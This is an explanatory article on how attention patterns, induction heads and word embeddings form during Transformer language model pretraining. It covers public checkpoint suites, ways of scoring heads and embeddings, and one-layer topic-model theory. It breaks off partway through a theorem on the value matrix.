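# How attention patterns and embeddings develop during Transformer language model training

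## What changes inside a Transformer while it trains

A Transformer is a neural network that handles a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could fill a given place in a text. Developers start with random weights (the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers) and run the network on a very large body of text in batches. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to make the words that actually occurred more probable. This main phase of training is called pretraining.

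Training changes a Transformer's weights but not its architecture or formulas. Yet the trained network contains parts whose jobs a person can describe. Some attention heads, the units that carry information from one place in the text to another, fetch the previous word, and others complete a phrase that occurred earlier. The vectors for "frog" and "toad" end up pointing in similar directions. Nobody programs these features. To learn how they arise, researchers compare checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), train small models on artificial text, and work out mathematically how the weights should change.

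### One sentence through a small model

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used a model with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and about 50 million weights for most of its experiments. Before a model of this size processes the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Each token's embedding is a list of 768 numbers looked up in the embedding matrix $W_E$, so both occurrences of "cat" have the same embedding. These embeddings carry no information about word order, so designers supply it separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding, while other models include position in the attention step.

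From here on, each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel. Whatever a first-layer head adds at a position is available to every later layer at that position. Because each head works in a small part of the space (here 96 of 768 dimensions), several heads can add information without overwriting one another.

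Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. Each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices, and the first three turn every $x_i$ into three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score for how well the two match. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

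$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, to the residual stream at position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues write the mixing step for all positions at once:

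$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $QK^{\top}$ is the table of all query–key dot products, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradient almost vanish, so learning stalls. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counters this.

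Suppose that at "sat" the scaled scores for "The", "cat" and "sat" are 0, 2 and 0. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the vector that the head adds to "sat" comes mostly from "cat". The next word, "on", has no effect because a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which is why the sum in the formula stops at $i$.

The network computes an attention pattern afresh for every text, so training can change it only indirectly, through $W_Q$ and $W_K$ or through earlier layers that alter $x$. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which determines where a head attends, from the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what it copies from there. Embeddings, by contrast, are weights, so one can read them directly from a checkpoint.

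A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. In the original Transformer, it expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's weights, according to Elhage and colleagues, who left them out of most of their analysis because they had much less success understanding them. Much of the theory also omits MLPs.

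An output matrix $W_U$ (the unembedding) turns the final vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Without the layers between $W_E$ and $W_U$, the model reduces to $W_U W_E$, and its predictions depend only on the current token. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the best it can then do is reproduce bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token directly follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

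### Two prediction tasks

Most large models today learn by next-token prediction. At every position the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training lowers the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, write the objective for $N$ texts of $T$ tokens as

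$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\Theta}\left(\text{token } t+1 \mid \text{tokens } 1,\dots,t\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, subtracts from each weight a small multiple $\eta$ (the learning rate) of the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that weight. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, about 10.8, and training starts from roughly there.

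The main alternative to next-word prediction is masked-word prediction, and its best-known use is in *BERT* (2018). The model learns to predict the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15 per cent of positions. If "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", training replaces it with a placeholder 80 per cent of the time, replaces it with a random word 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. There is no causal mask, so each position can use context from both sides.

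*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) began the mathematical study of how a Transformer learns the topics of a text. It uses masked prediction, which fits its starting point, an observation about the embeddings of a trained BERT model. Masked prediction probably also makes the calculation easier. When every position attends evenly to the whole document, every position receives the same average of the document's words, so one calculation covers them all. With a causal mask, the third position would receive an average over three words and the three-hundredth an average over three hundred.

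Large models are instead trained left to right, for practical reasons. This gives a training signal at every token rather than at 15 per cent of them, and the model can generate text by repeatedly sampling a next token and appending it. The difference matters when applying theory from masked models to current ones, because heads in a masked model can attend to later tokens, which heads in a next-token model never do.

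### The state before training

At the start of training, the weights are small random numbers, so the queries and keys are also small and their dot products are close to zero. The softmax over these $n$ nearly equal scores gives each position a weight of about $1/n$, so attention is close to uniform.

One can check this on real models with attention entropy, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines for position $i$ as $H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$. It is near zero when a single position takes all the weight and near $\log n$ when attention spreads evenly over $n$ positions. Dividing by $\log n$ gives normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the language model of *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), normalised entropy stayed at or above 0.95 in every measured layer up to training step 128. It then fell quickly in the deeper layers, going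 from 0.98 to 0.65 in layer 3 and from 0.95 to 0.54 in layer 12 by step 512. Layer 1 was still at 0.98 at step 1,000.

Untrained embeddings carry no meaning. The cosine similarity of two random vectors of 768 numbers (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so "frog" starts out about as similar to "toad" as to "calculus". In a BERT model with random weights, Li and colleagues divided the average embedding similarity of words from the same topic by that of words from different topics, and did the same for attention weights. All the ratios were between 0.999 and 1.001, so any ratio clearly above 1 in a trained model must come from training.

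Uniform attention limits what a model can learn first. A head that weights all positions equally adds a plain average of the value vectors, which conveys which words are in the text but not their order, apart from any position information in those vectors. The head is also slow to leave this state. Li and colleagues explain that the gradient for the key matrix contains the query matrix as a factor, and that matrix is close to zero, whereas the gradient for the value matrix contains the attention weights, which sum to one.

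### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

The induction head is the best-understood product of training. Given a sequence A B … A, it attends to B, the token after the earlier A, and so raises the probability that B comes next. In the example text, A is "cat", at positions 2 and 9, and B is "sat", at position 3, counting the full stop as a token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers that produces this behaviour.

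The earlier one is a previous-token head, which attends to the position just before the current one. At position 3 ("sat"), it attends to position 2 ("cat") and adds a vector that encodes "cat" to the residual stream. The stream at "sat" then encodes both the token itself and the fact that "cat" came before it. The head does the same at the other positions, so the stream at "on" also encodes that "sat" came before it.

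The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 9, its query encodes the current token, "cat". Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head added, so the key at position 3 also encodes "cat". Because this key matches the query, the head attends mostly to "sat" at position 3. The value matrix then extracts that token's own identity, and the output matrices convert it into a higher score for "sat" as the next token.

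In symbols, if $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, the induction head's score for position $j$ contains the term

$$(W_Q\, e_i)\cdot(W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}),$$

in which "prev" marks the matrices of the previous-token head. After training this term is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because one head's output enters another head's keys. They note that models whose residual stream contains position embeddings have a second algorithm available for the same job. And when the current token has no earlier occurrence, the induction heads in their small models attend to the first token of the text and do next to nothing.

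A single layer cannot do this, because its keys depend only on each token and its position. A one-layer head at the second "cat" could still attend to "sat" if "sat" often follows "cat" in the training text, but it cannot check whether "sat" followed "cat" here. Elhage and colleagues found this crude copying throughout their one-layer models. Aoyama and colleagues, summarising earlier proofs and experiments, report that the task requires two layers unless the model's width grows exponentially. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on a random sequence of tokens shown twice, because statistics learned in training don't help there and the model needs a rule that works for any A and B.

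Real networks contain these heads. The model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has 3 million weights, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Two of its first-layer heads are previous-token heads, and two of its second-layer heads are induction heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examines three pretrained models with 124 to 410 million weights. Each has exactly one extreme previous-token head, whose attention to the preceding position is 23,000 to 82,000 times the baseline.

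### Why study artificial text

Nobody has a full description of how English text is produced, so we don't know the best possible prediction at a given point or which positions a head should attend to. Artificial text avoids this problem because we know its generative model, the random procedure that produces the documents. Li and colleagues use a simplified form of latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model. For each document, it draws a few topics from a list, then generates each word by picking one of those topics at random and a word from that topic's vocabulary. Word order carries no information in these documents, and every word belongs to exactly one topic, so we can work out which weights are optimal and compare them with the ones that training finds.

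Artificial text can also separate causes that occur together in natural text. A model may predict "Obama" after "Barack" because the pair occurred earlier in the same document or because it is common in the training data, and usually both are true. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) separates these causes with a vocabulary of 16 common and 64 rare tokens. Each sequence contains four pairs and then a query. One test uses only rare tokens, so the answer has to come from the context. The other uses common tokens and leaves the target pair out of the sequence, so the answer has to come from the weights.

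When a task determines the correct attention pattern, researchers can bias a model's attention towards it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a model on one such task had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps. With its attention scores biased towards the correct pattern, it converged in under 1,000, which suggests that finding the pattern was the slow part. This experiment is not possible on Wikipedia text, because the correct pattern is unknown.

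Im and colleagues object that earlier theory is unrealistic because it relied on synthetic language, on networks without position information or residual connections, and on training schedules that freeze some weights while others train. Li and colleagues study a model with a single layer, no residual connection and no normalisation. Their analysis of attention freezes weights in turn, although their experiments also train all the weights together.

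### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof shows what must happen under its assumptions, and can explain why, but it does not apply to a network that violates them in a way that matters. Experiments on synthetic text can show that some property of the data is enough to produce a given structure, but not that natural text produces it the same way. Checkpoints of real models show the order and timing of changes, though two changes that appear together may share a cause or merely coincide. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence about induction heads as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the claim that these heads account for most learning from context in large ones. Changing one part of training while holding the rest fixed comes closest to establishing causes in realistic settings. When Aoyama and colleagues cut the context to 16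 tokens or fewer, for example, induction heads did not form within a billion tokens of natural text. Interventions on a trained network answer a narrower question. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, sets the output of groups of heads to zero and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. A large drop in accuracy shows that the network relies on those heads at that checkpoint, but not why training produced them.

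## How heads and embeddings are measured from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers can observe pretraining only at the points where someone saved the weights. Most developers publish only the final model, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) names the shortage of intermediate checkpoints as a major obstacle to studying pretraining. Research on how heads and embeddings develop therefore depends first on a few public checkpoint suites and on which training steps they cover.

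### Public checkpoints

Studies usually use Pythia, a suite of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. EleutherAI saved every model at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and *Pythia* (2023) stresses that each checkpoint can be linked to the exact data used up to that point.

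According to Aoyama and colleagues, earlier work dates the appearance of induction heads to between 64 million and 3 billion tokens of training. Pythia reaches 1.07 billion tokens at step 512 and 2.1 billion at step 1,000, so its early checkpoints cover most of that range.

Few other suites include many checkpoints from early in training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes many checkpoints of its OLMo models, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 for one of them, with at least one every 1,000 steps. But Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first OLMo had already trained on about 4 billion tokens at its earliest checkpoint, by which time its induction heads had probably formed. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the newer suites for its study of early training and kept only Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, mostly because the others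 have too few checkpoints from the first thousand steps.

| Suite | Earliest checkpoints after initialisation |
|---|---|
| Pythia | Steps 1, 2, 4, … 512, then 1,000 |
| OLMo (2024) | Step 1,000, about 4 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Step 150; the next that He and colleagues used is step 600 |
| Olmo 3 | Step 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | Step 5,000, about 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps, about 94 billion tokens |

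OLMo 2 is better than its predecessor here, but not ideal. If its steps also cover about 4 million tokens, steps 150 and 600 fall at roughly 0.6 and 2.5 billion tokens, and much of the interesting period lies between them.

Researchers often use fewer checkpoints than a suite offers, because testing each one takes computation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows attention heads through all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model but only 20 of the 410-million-weight model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several suites at roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for skills that take hundreds of billions of tokens to develop, but induction heads would finish forming before the second measurement. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models and saved 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens, starting at 250,000 tokens.

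A checkpoint also differs from a model whose full training run used the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained fully on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematics. A full run lowers its learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run is taken before that happens.

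Separating regular patterns from accidents also requires several runs of the same model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with the full 154 checkpoints for each run. The new runs use different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training data. Earlier collections were narrower. One has 25 BERT models but only 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five of them, and another has ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes with 600 checkpoints each.

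### Scoring a head

The prefix-matching score puts a number on the repeated-sequence test for induction heads. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, it is a head's average attention, over the second copy, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If $n=3$ and the tokens are P, Q, R, the model reads P Q R P Q R and the sum runs over positions 4, 5 and 6.

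| Position | Token | Position that should receive attention | Weight in an example head | Weight if attention is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | 2 (Q) | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Q | 3 (R) | 0.6 | 1/5 |
| 6 | R | 4 (P) | 0.5 | 1/6 |

The example head scores $(0.7+0.6+0.5)/3 = 0.6$. An untrained head with uniform attention scores about 0.21 on a sequence this short, so researchers use longer ones, usually 50 tokens, on which uniform attention scores only about 0.014.

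Attention scores are harder to interpret for models with short contexts, because the test sequences must also be short. Aoyama and colleagues set $n$ to half the context length, up to a maximum of 50. In their simulations of random attention, a weight had to exceed 0.72 to count as better than chance in a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 in a context of 8 and 0.16 in a context of 16. With 4 tokens, $n=2$, so the target is always the previous position and a plain previous-token head would get a perfect score.

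The prefix-matching score covers only where a head attends. Logit attribution measures what the head then does to the prediction. A logit is the score that the model gives a token before the final softmax, and one obtains a head's direct contribution to all the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding:

$$c_i = W_U W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The vector $c_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token. Following Olsson and colleagues, Aoyama and colleagues centre the contributions to the tokens in the test sequence, keep the positive ones, and compare the contribution to the correct token with those to the others. At the second P in the example, a working induction head raises Q but not P or R.

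Two further measures apply to the whole model. Recall accuracy is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks first, and mean rank is the average place of the correct token in the model's ranking of the vocabulary:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_i = x_i], \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \text{rank}_i(x_i).$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's top prediction from tokens 1 to $i-1$. Accuracy cannot reach 1, because after the first P Q R nothing indicates that the sequence is about to start again. A model that copies perfectly predicts two out of three tokens correctly in the example, and 49 out of 50 in the usual test.

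Mean rank and accuracy can show different amounts of progress. If the correct token climbs from place 50,257 to place 2, the mean rank improves greatly but accuracy stays at zero. In a model with 125 million weights that Aoyama and colleagues tracked closely, all four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind the others.

### Comparing embeddings

For embeddings, the basic comparison is between two rows of the embedding matrix. The inner product $e_a \cdot e_b$ grows both when the vectors point in similar directions and when they are long. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length:

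$$\cos(e_a, e_b) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a \rVert\, \lVert e_b \rVert}.$$

The same-topic ratio turns such comparisons into one number for a whole model. With $s(a,b)$ for either similarity, it is

$$\frac{\text{average of } s(a,b) \text{ over pairs of different words from the same topic}}{\text{average of } s(a,b) \text{ over pairs of words from different topics}}.$$

For attention, the average attention weight between the two words replaces $s(a,b)$. Pairs of identical words are excluded because a vector always resembles itself.

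Real text comes without topic labels, so Li and colleagues constructed them. They fitted an LDA model with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia, removed very common words such as "the", and kept only the most probable words of each topic, with each word in a single topic. The cutoff is a fraction of the vocabulary, so with BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens, their strictest setting leaves about 15 words per topic and their loosest about 60. BERT's cosine ratio is 1.21 at the strictest setting and 1.11 at the loosest, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the cutoff.

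Comparing ratios across models also requires care. Suppose that in one model, same-topic pairs have an average cosine of 0.30 and other pairs 0.25, and in another the averages are 0.06 and 0.01. The gap is 0.05 in both, but the ratios are 1.2 and 6. Li and colleagues report a cosine ratio of 5.98 for ELECTRA and 1.21 for BERT at the same setting. Some of that difference may come from a small denominator rather than stronger topic structure.

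Document length biases attention ratios. Attention weights from one position sum to one, so the average weight in a document of $N$ tokens is $1/N$. Longer documents also tend to cover more topics, so a larger share of their word pairs come from different topics. When pairs from many documents are pooled, the different-topic pairs come mostly from long documents, where weights are smaller on average. Same-topic pairs then seem to attract more attention even in a model that has learned nothing.

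A small case shows the size of the effect. One document has 10 different words from a single topic, and another has 100 different words, 50 from each of two topics. Attention is uniform, so every weight is 0.1 in the first document and 0.01 in the second. The first contributes 90 same-topic pairs, and the second contributes 4,900 same-topic and 5,000 different-topic pairs. The average same-topic weight is

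$$\frac{90 \times 0.1 + 4{,}900 \times 0.01}{4{,}990} \approx 0.0116,$$

while the average different-topic weight is 0.01. The ratio is 1.16, although this model pays no attention to topics at all. Li and colleagues' attention ratios for trained BERT lie between 1.22 and 1.32, so an uncorrected bias of this kind could account for a good part of such a result.

Li and colleagues correct for this bias by multiplying every weight by the length of its document and dividing by 100. Both documents then have an average weight of 0.01, and the ratio falls to 1. They found the bias in both synthetic text and Wikipedia. Their attention ratios for an untrained BERT model, which are almost exactly 1, already include this correction.

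They worked with models that attend in both directions. In a next-token model, position $i$ can attend to only $i$ positions, so its average attention weight is $1/i$ and the correction should depend on both position and document.

### Dating a change

A series of checkpoints gives a curve, and to compare runs researchers need to reduce the curve to a date. Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching score. These represent a flat stretch near zero, a steep rise and a plateau. As a formula, the fitted score at time $t$ is

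$$\hat{s}(t) = b + m_1 t + (m_2 - m_1)\max(0,\, t-\tau_1) + (m_3 - m_2)\max(0,\, t-\tau_2),$$

where $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the three slopes and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the knots at which the lines meet. The first knot, $\tau_1$, is the emergence point, and $m_2$ measures how fast the head develops afterwards.

Some researchers instead date the change by the steepest point of the curve, and others by the first checkpoint above a fixed threshold, which can give different dates. For example, if a score stays at 0.02 until 40 million tokens, rises steadily to 0.62 at 100 million, and then stays level, the first knot is at 40 million tokens, but the score doesn't cross a threshold of 0.3 until 68 million. Some researchers date stages from the whole model instead, for example with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the model's complexity near its current weights. Which model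 forms a head first can also depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. With smaller batches, Aoyama and colleagues' models formed induction heads after more steps but fewer tokens.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* dates the emergence of abilities rather than heads. An ability emerges when the model's top prediction for a given prompt first becomes correct, and its date is the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before. A binary search finds the first correct checkpoint by testing about 8 of the 154. This works only if a model that has become correct stays correct, which the paper verified for its own prompts but which may not hold for other tasks.

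### Where the measures mislead

A model's average loss can fall steadily while its performance on a particular task gets worse and then recovers. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports an example in Pythia models. In each prompt, a sentence mentions Mary and John going to a store, then names John again as he hands someone a drink, and breaks off before the recipient's name. The model should supply "Mary", but early in training Pythia models come to prefer the repeated name. The 160-million-weight model starts near chance, picks the right name of the two in only 32 per cent of prompts at step 2,000, and is almost always right by the end of training. Its average loss on ordinary text falls steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

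The same experiments bear on which heads to follow. One method is to find the important heads in the finished model and trace them backwards, as Dahiya and Blondin did for the head that most strongly lowers the repeated name's logit at the end of training. At step 2,000, this head gives under one per cent of its attention to the repeated mention and has almost no direct effect on that name's logit. The head's later effect is missing at this point, but that does not yet explain why the model does worse than chance.

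For that, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads afresh at step 2,000. A first screen found 21 of the 144 heads that might be pushing the model towards the wrong name. When they replaced the outputs of a set chosen from these heads with average outputs from prompts that repeat no name, the logit of the correct name rose by 0.80 relative to the wrong one. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another, which matters because the heads that do best on any one set do so partly by chance. Someone who looked only at heads that matter in the finished model would have had no reason to examine these.

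Taking the highest prefix-matching score among all heads at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but the resulting curve may combine scores from several heads, each the highest for a while, and look like the growth of a single head.

A head can attend strongly to a position and copy almost nothing from it, which is why researchers report logit attribution alongside the prefix-matching score. Logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. Patching experiments, which swap parts of the computation between checkpoints, can include those indirect effects.

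Any measurement that passes through the unembedding has a further problem early in training, because the unembedding is still being trained too. He and colleagues took the final hidden state of a 1-billion-weight Pythia model at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The state favours "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's unembedding, but "are" when decoded with the finished model's. In the 6.9-billion-weight model at step 512, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

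Using a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by all checkpoints, He et al. place the main reorganisation of Pythia's unembedding between about steps 512 and 1,600. Induction heads form at about the same time. Unlike the prefix-matching score, logit attribution and recall accuracy depend on the unembedding, so during this period they may date a head too late.

Using the finished unembedding for every checkpoint is an imperfect remedy because the results can depend on how that matrix is oriented. At step 1,000, it raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80 to 92.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent after He and colleagues rotated the finished matrix to line up with the early one.

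Wide spacing between checkpoints can make gradual changes look sudden. *Emergent Capabilities* describes the probability of the correct token as jumping between one checkpoint and the next. But after step 1,000, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a steady climb between them would look the same. The spacing also means the paper's midpoint dates can be wrong by up to 500 steps in either direction. Dahiya and Blondin trained a separate 160-million-weight model, saved it every 50 steps around the dip, and found its low point at step 2,850. Among the official model's saved checkpoints, the low point is at step 2,000, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

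How much a single seed can mislead depends on the measurement. The step at which a model learns a particular ability varies a lot between seeds. *Emergent Capabilities* compared ten seeds at each model size and found that they learned to continue a repeated string at very different steps. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between different seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled around 0.5, so models with similar accuracy still disagreed on many questions.

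Broader patterns are more consistent between runs. The dip below chance appeared in all nine extra 160-million-weight runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds each and got similar emergence points every time. Only two of the fifty PolyPythias runs were outliers in final accuracy, both at 410 million weights and both with spikes in their loss. The original Pythia suite has only one run per model above that size, so it cannot show how much the timing measured in its largest models depends on the seed.

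## Theory: one-layer models trained on topic-model text

When the text and the network are simple enough, researchers can write an exact formula for the best weights and study why gradient descent moves towards them. For topics, the main result of this kind comes from Li and colleagues, who worked out what a one-layer Transformer learns from documents generated by a topic model.

### What a perfect predictor must know

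Latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan proposed in 2003, ignores word order. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document has its own mixture of topics, for example 70 per cent animals and 30 per cent music. The model draws this mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how many topics a typical document has. When the parameter is 0.1, most documents concentrate on a few topics. For each word in the document, the model picks a topic from the mixture and draws a word from that topic. If "frog" has probability 0.02 under animals and 0 under music, its probability at every position in the example document is $0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.014$. In general, if column $k$ of a matrix $B$ holds the word probabilities of topic $k$, and $w$ holds the document's mixture, the document's word probabilities are $Bw$.

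The best prediction of a hidden word from a document's visible words $x$ is $B\,\mathbb{E}[w \mid x]$, the word probabilities under the expected topic mixture. *Understanding The Robustness of Self-supervised Learning Through Topic Modeling* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if no topic's word distribution is a weighted combination of the others, multiplying this prediction by the pseudo-inverse of $B$ recovers $\mathbb{E}[w \mid x]$. The expected mixture can therefore be recovered from the output of any network that predicts hidden words as well as possible, whatever its architecture. If the network predicts two hidden words jointly, the variances of the mixture can also be recovered, and predicting more words jointly gives higher moments. If the network's loss is slightly above the minimum, the recovered values are approximate, with a squared error at most proportional to the excess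 loss.

Ordinary inference in a topic model requires an assumption about how topic mixtures are distributed, but the masked-prediction objective does not. LDA's assumption is wrong if, for example, documents about mathematics also tend to be about physics. In synthetic tests, Luo and colleagues found that masked prediction did about as well as inference with the correct topic model and better than inference with an incorrect one.

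Their theorem assumes a network that has already reached a low loss. It does not show whether gradient descent on a Transformer would reach such a loss, or which weights would then hold the topic information.

### The simplified text and the simplified network

Li and colleagues study those two questions with a stricter version of LDA. It has $T$ topics of $v$ words each. Each document uses $\tau$ randomly chosen topics in equal shares, and all words within a topic are equally likely. Documents are infinitely long, so each word from a document's topics makes up exactly $1/(\tau v)$ of it, and no other words appear. The proofs depend on the topics having no words in common, so they don't cover a word like "bank", which belongs to both finance and rivers. Unequal word probabilities within a topic would only complicate the notation.

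Training uses masked prediction as in BERT. It selects a fraction $p_m$ of positions to predict. Of these, a fraction $p_c$ keep their original word and a fraction $p_r$ receive a random one. BERT uses $p_m = 0.15$, $p_c = 0.1$ and $p_r = 0.1$.

The network has one layer and one attention head, with no residual connection, normalisation, MLP or position information. Its output at position $i$ is

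$$f_i = W_E^{\top} W_V \sum_j A_{ij} W_E\, x_j + b,$$

where $x_j$ is a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a 1 in the place of the visible token), $b$ is a constant vector, and the embedding matrix $W_E$ also serves as the unembedding. The matrix $W_V$ does the work of both the value and the output matrix.

The loss is the squared distance between $f_i$ and the one-hot vector of the correct word. Squared loss has finite optima that can be written explicitly. Real language models use logarithmic loss, whose optimal scores are often infinite and are not unique, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

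Under uniform attention, the average that every position receives is the list of visible-token frequencies. The best output is then the frequencies of the words in the original document, so the network only has to undo the masking. Let $r = 1-(1-p_c)p_m$ be the share of positions that masking leaves alone. BERT's rates give $r = 0.865$. With ten topics of ten words and a document on two of them, the visible frequencies are:

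- 0.12 for the placeholder
- $0.865 \times 0.05 + 0.00015 = 0.0434$ for each of the 20 words in the document's topics
- 0.00015 for each of the other 80 words, which appear only as random replacements

The network should turn these into 0.05 for each of the 20 words and 0 for the rest.

### Embeddings under uniform attention

The first theorem covers a model in which attention is uniform, $W_V$ is the identity matrix, and only the embeddings are trained. The output depends on $E = W_E^{\top}W_E$, the table of inner products between all pairs of embeddings. Li and colleagues prove that at any optimum, a word's average inner product with the words of its own topic exceeds its average with the words of any other topic by $1/(rv)$, which is 0.116 in the example.

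This result formalizes the claim that words from one topic end up with similar embeddings, but it does not guarantee that they do, because the average includes the word's inner product with itself. One optimum gives all the words of a topic the same vector, so every inner product within the topic is 0.116. Another, with equally low loss, makes all the embeddings perpendicular to each other, each with a squared length of 1.156. The average over a topic's ten words is still 0.116, from one value of 1.156 and nine zeros, but "frog" is no closer to "toad" than to "calculus".

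In real models, limited embedding dimensions and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) both favour the shared version. Perpendicular embeddings need one dimension per word, but a real model has to fit a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens into a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. The shared version needs only one dimension per topic. Its total squared length is also a tenth of the perpendicular version's, so weight decay pushes training towards it. Neither argument is part of the theorem.

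### The value matrix, worked through

The second theorem removes the embeddings' contribution. Li and colleagues replace the embeddings with the one-hot vectors themselves, keep attention uniform, set $b$ to zero, and train only $W_V$. Row $i$, column $j$ of $W_V$ is now the amount that a visible token $j$ adds to the score of word $i$. Many matrices reach the lowest loss. To single one out, Li and colleagues add a small penalty on squared weights and let it shrink to zero, which leaves the best-fitting matrix with the smallest entries. That matrix has only two values outside the placeholder's row and column:

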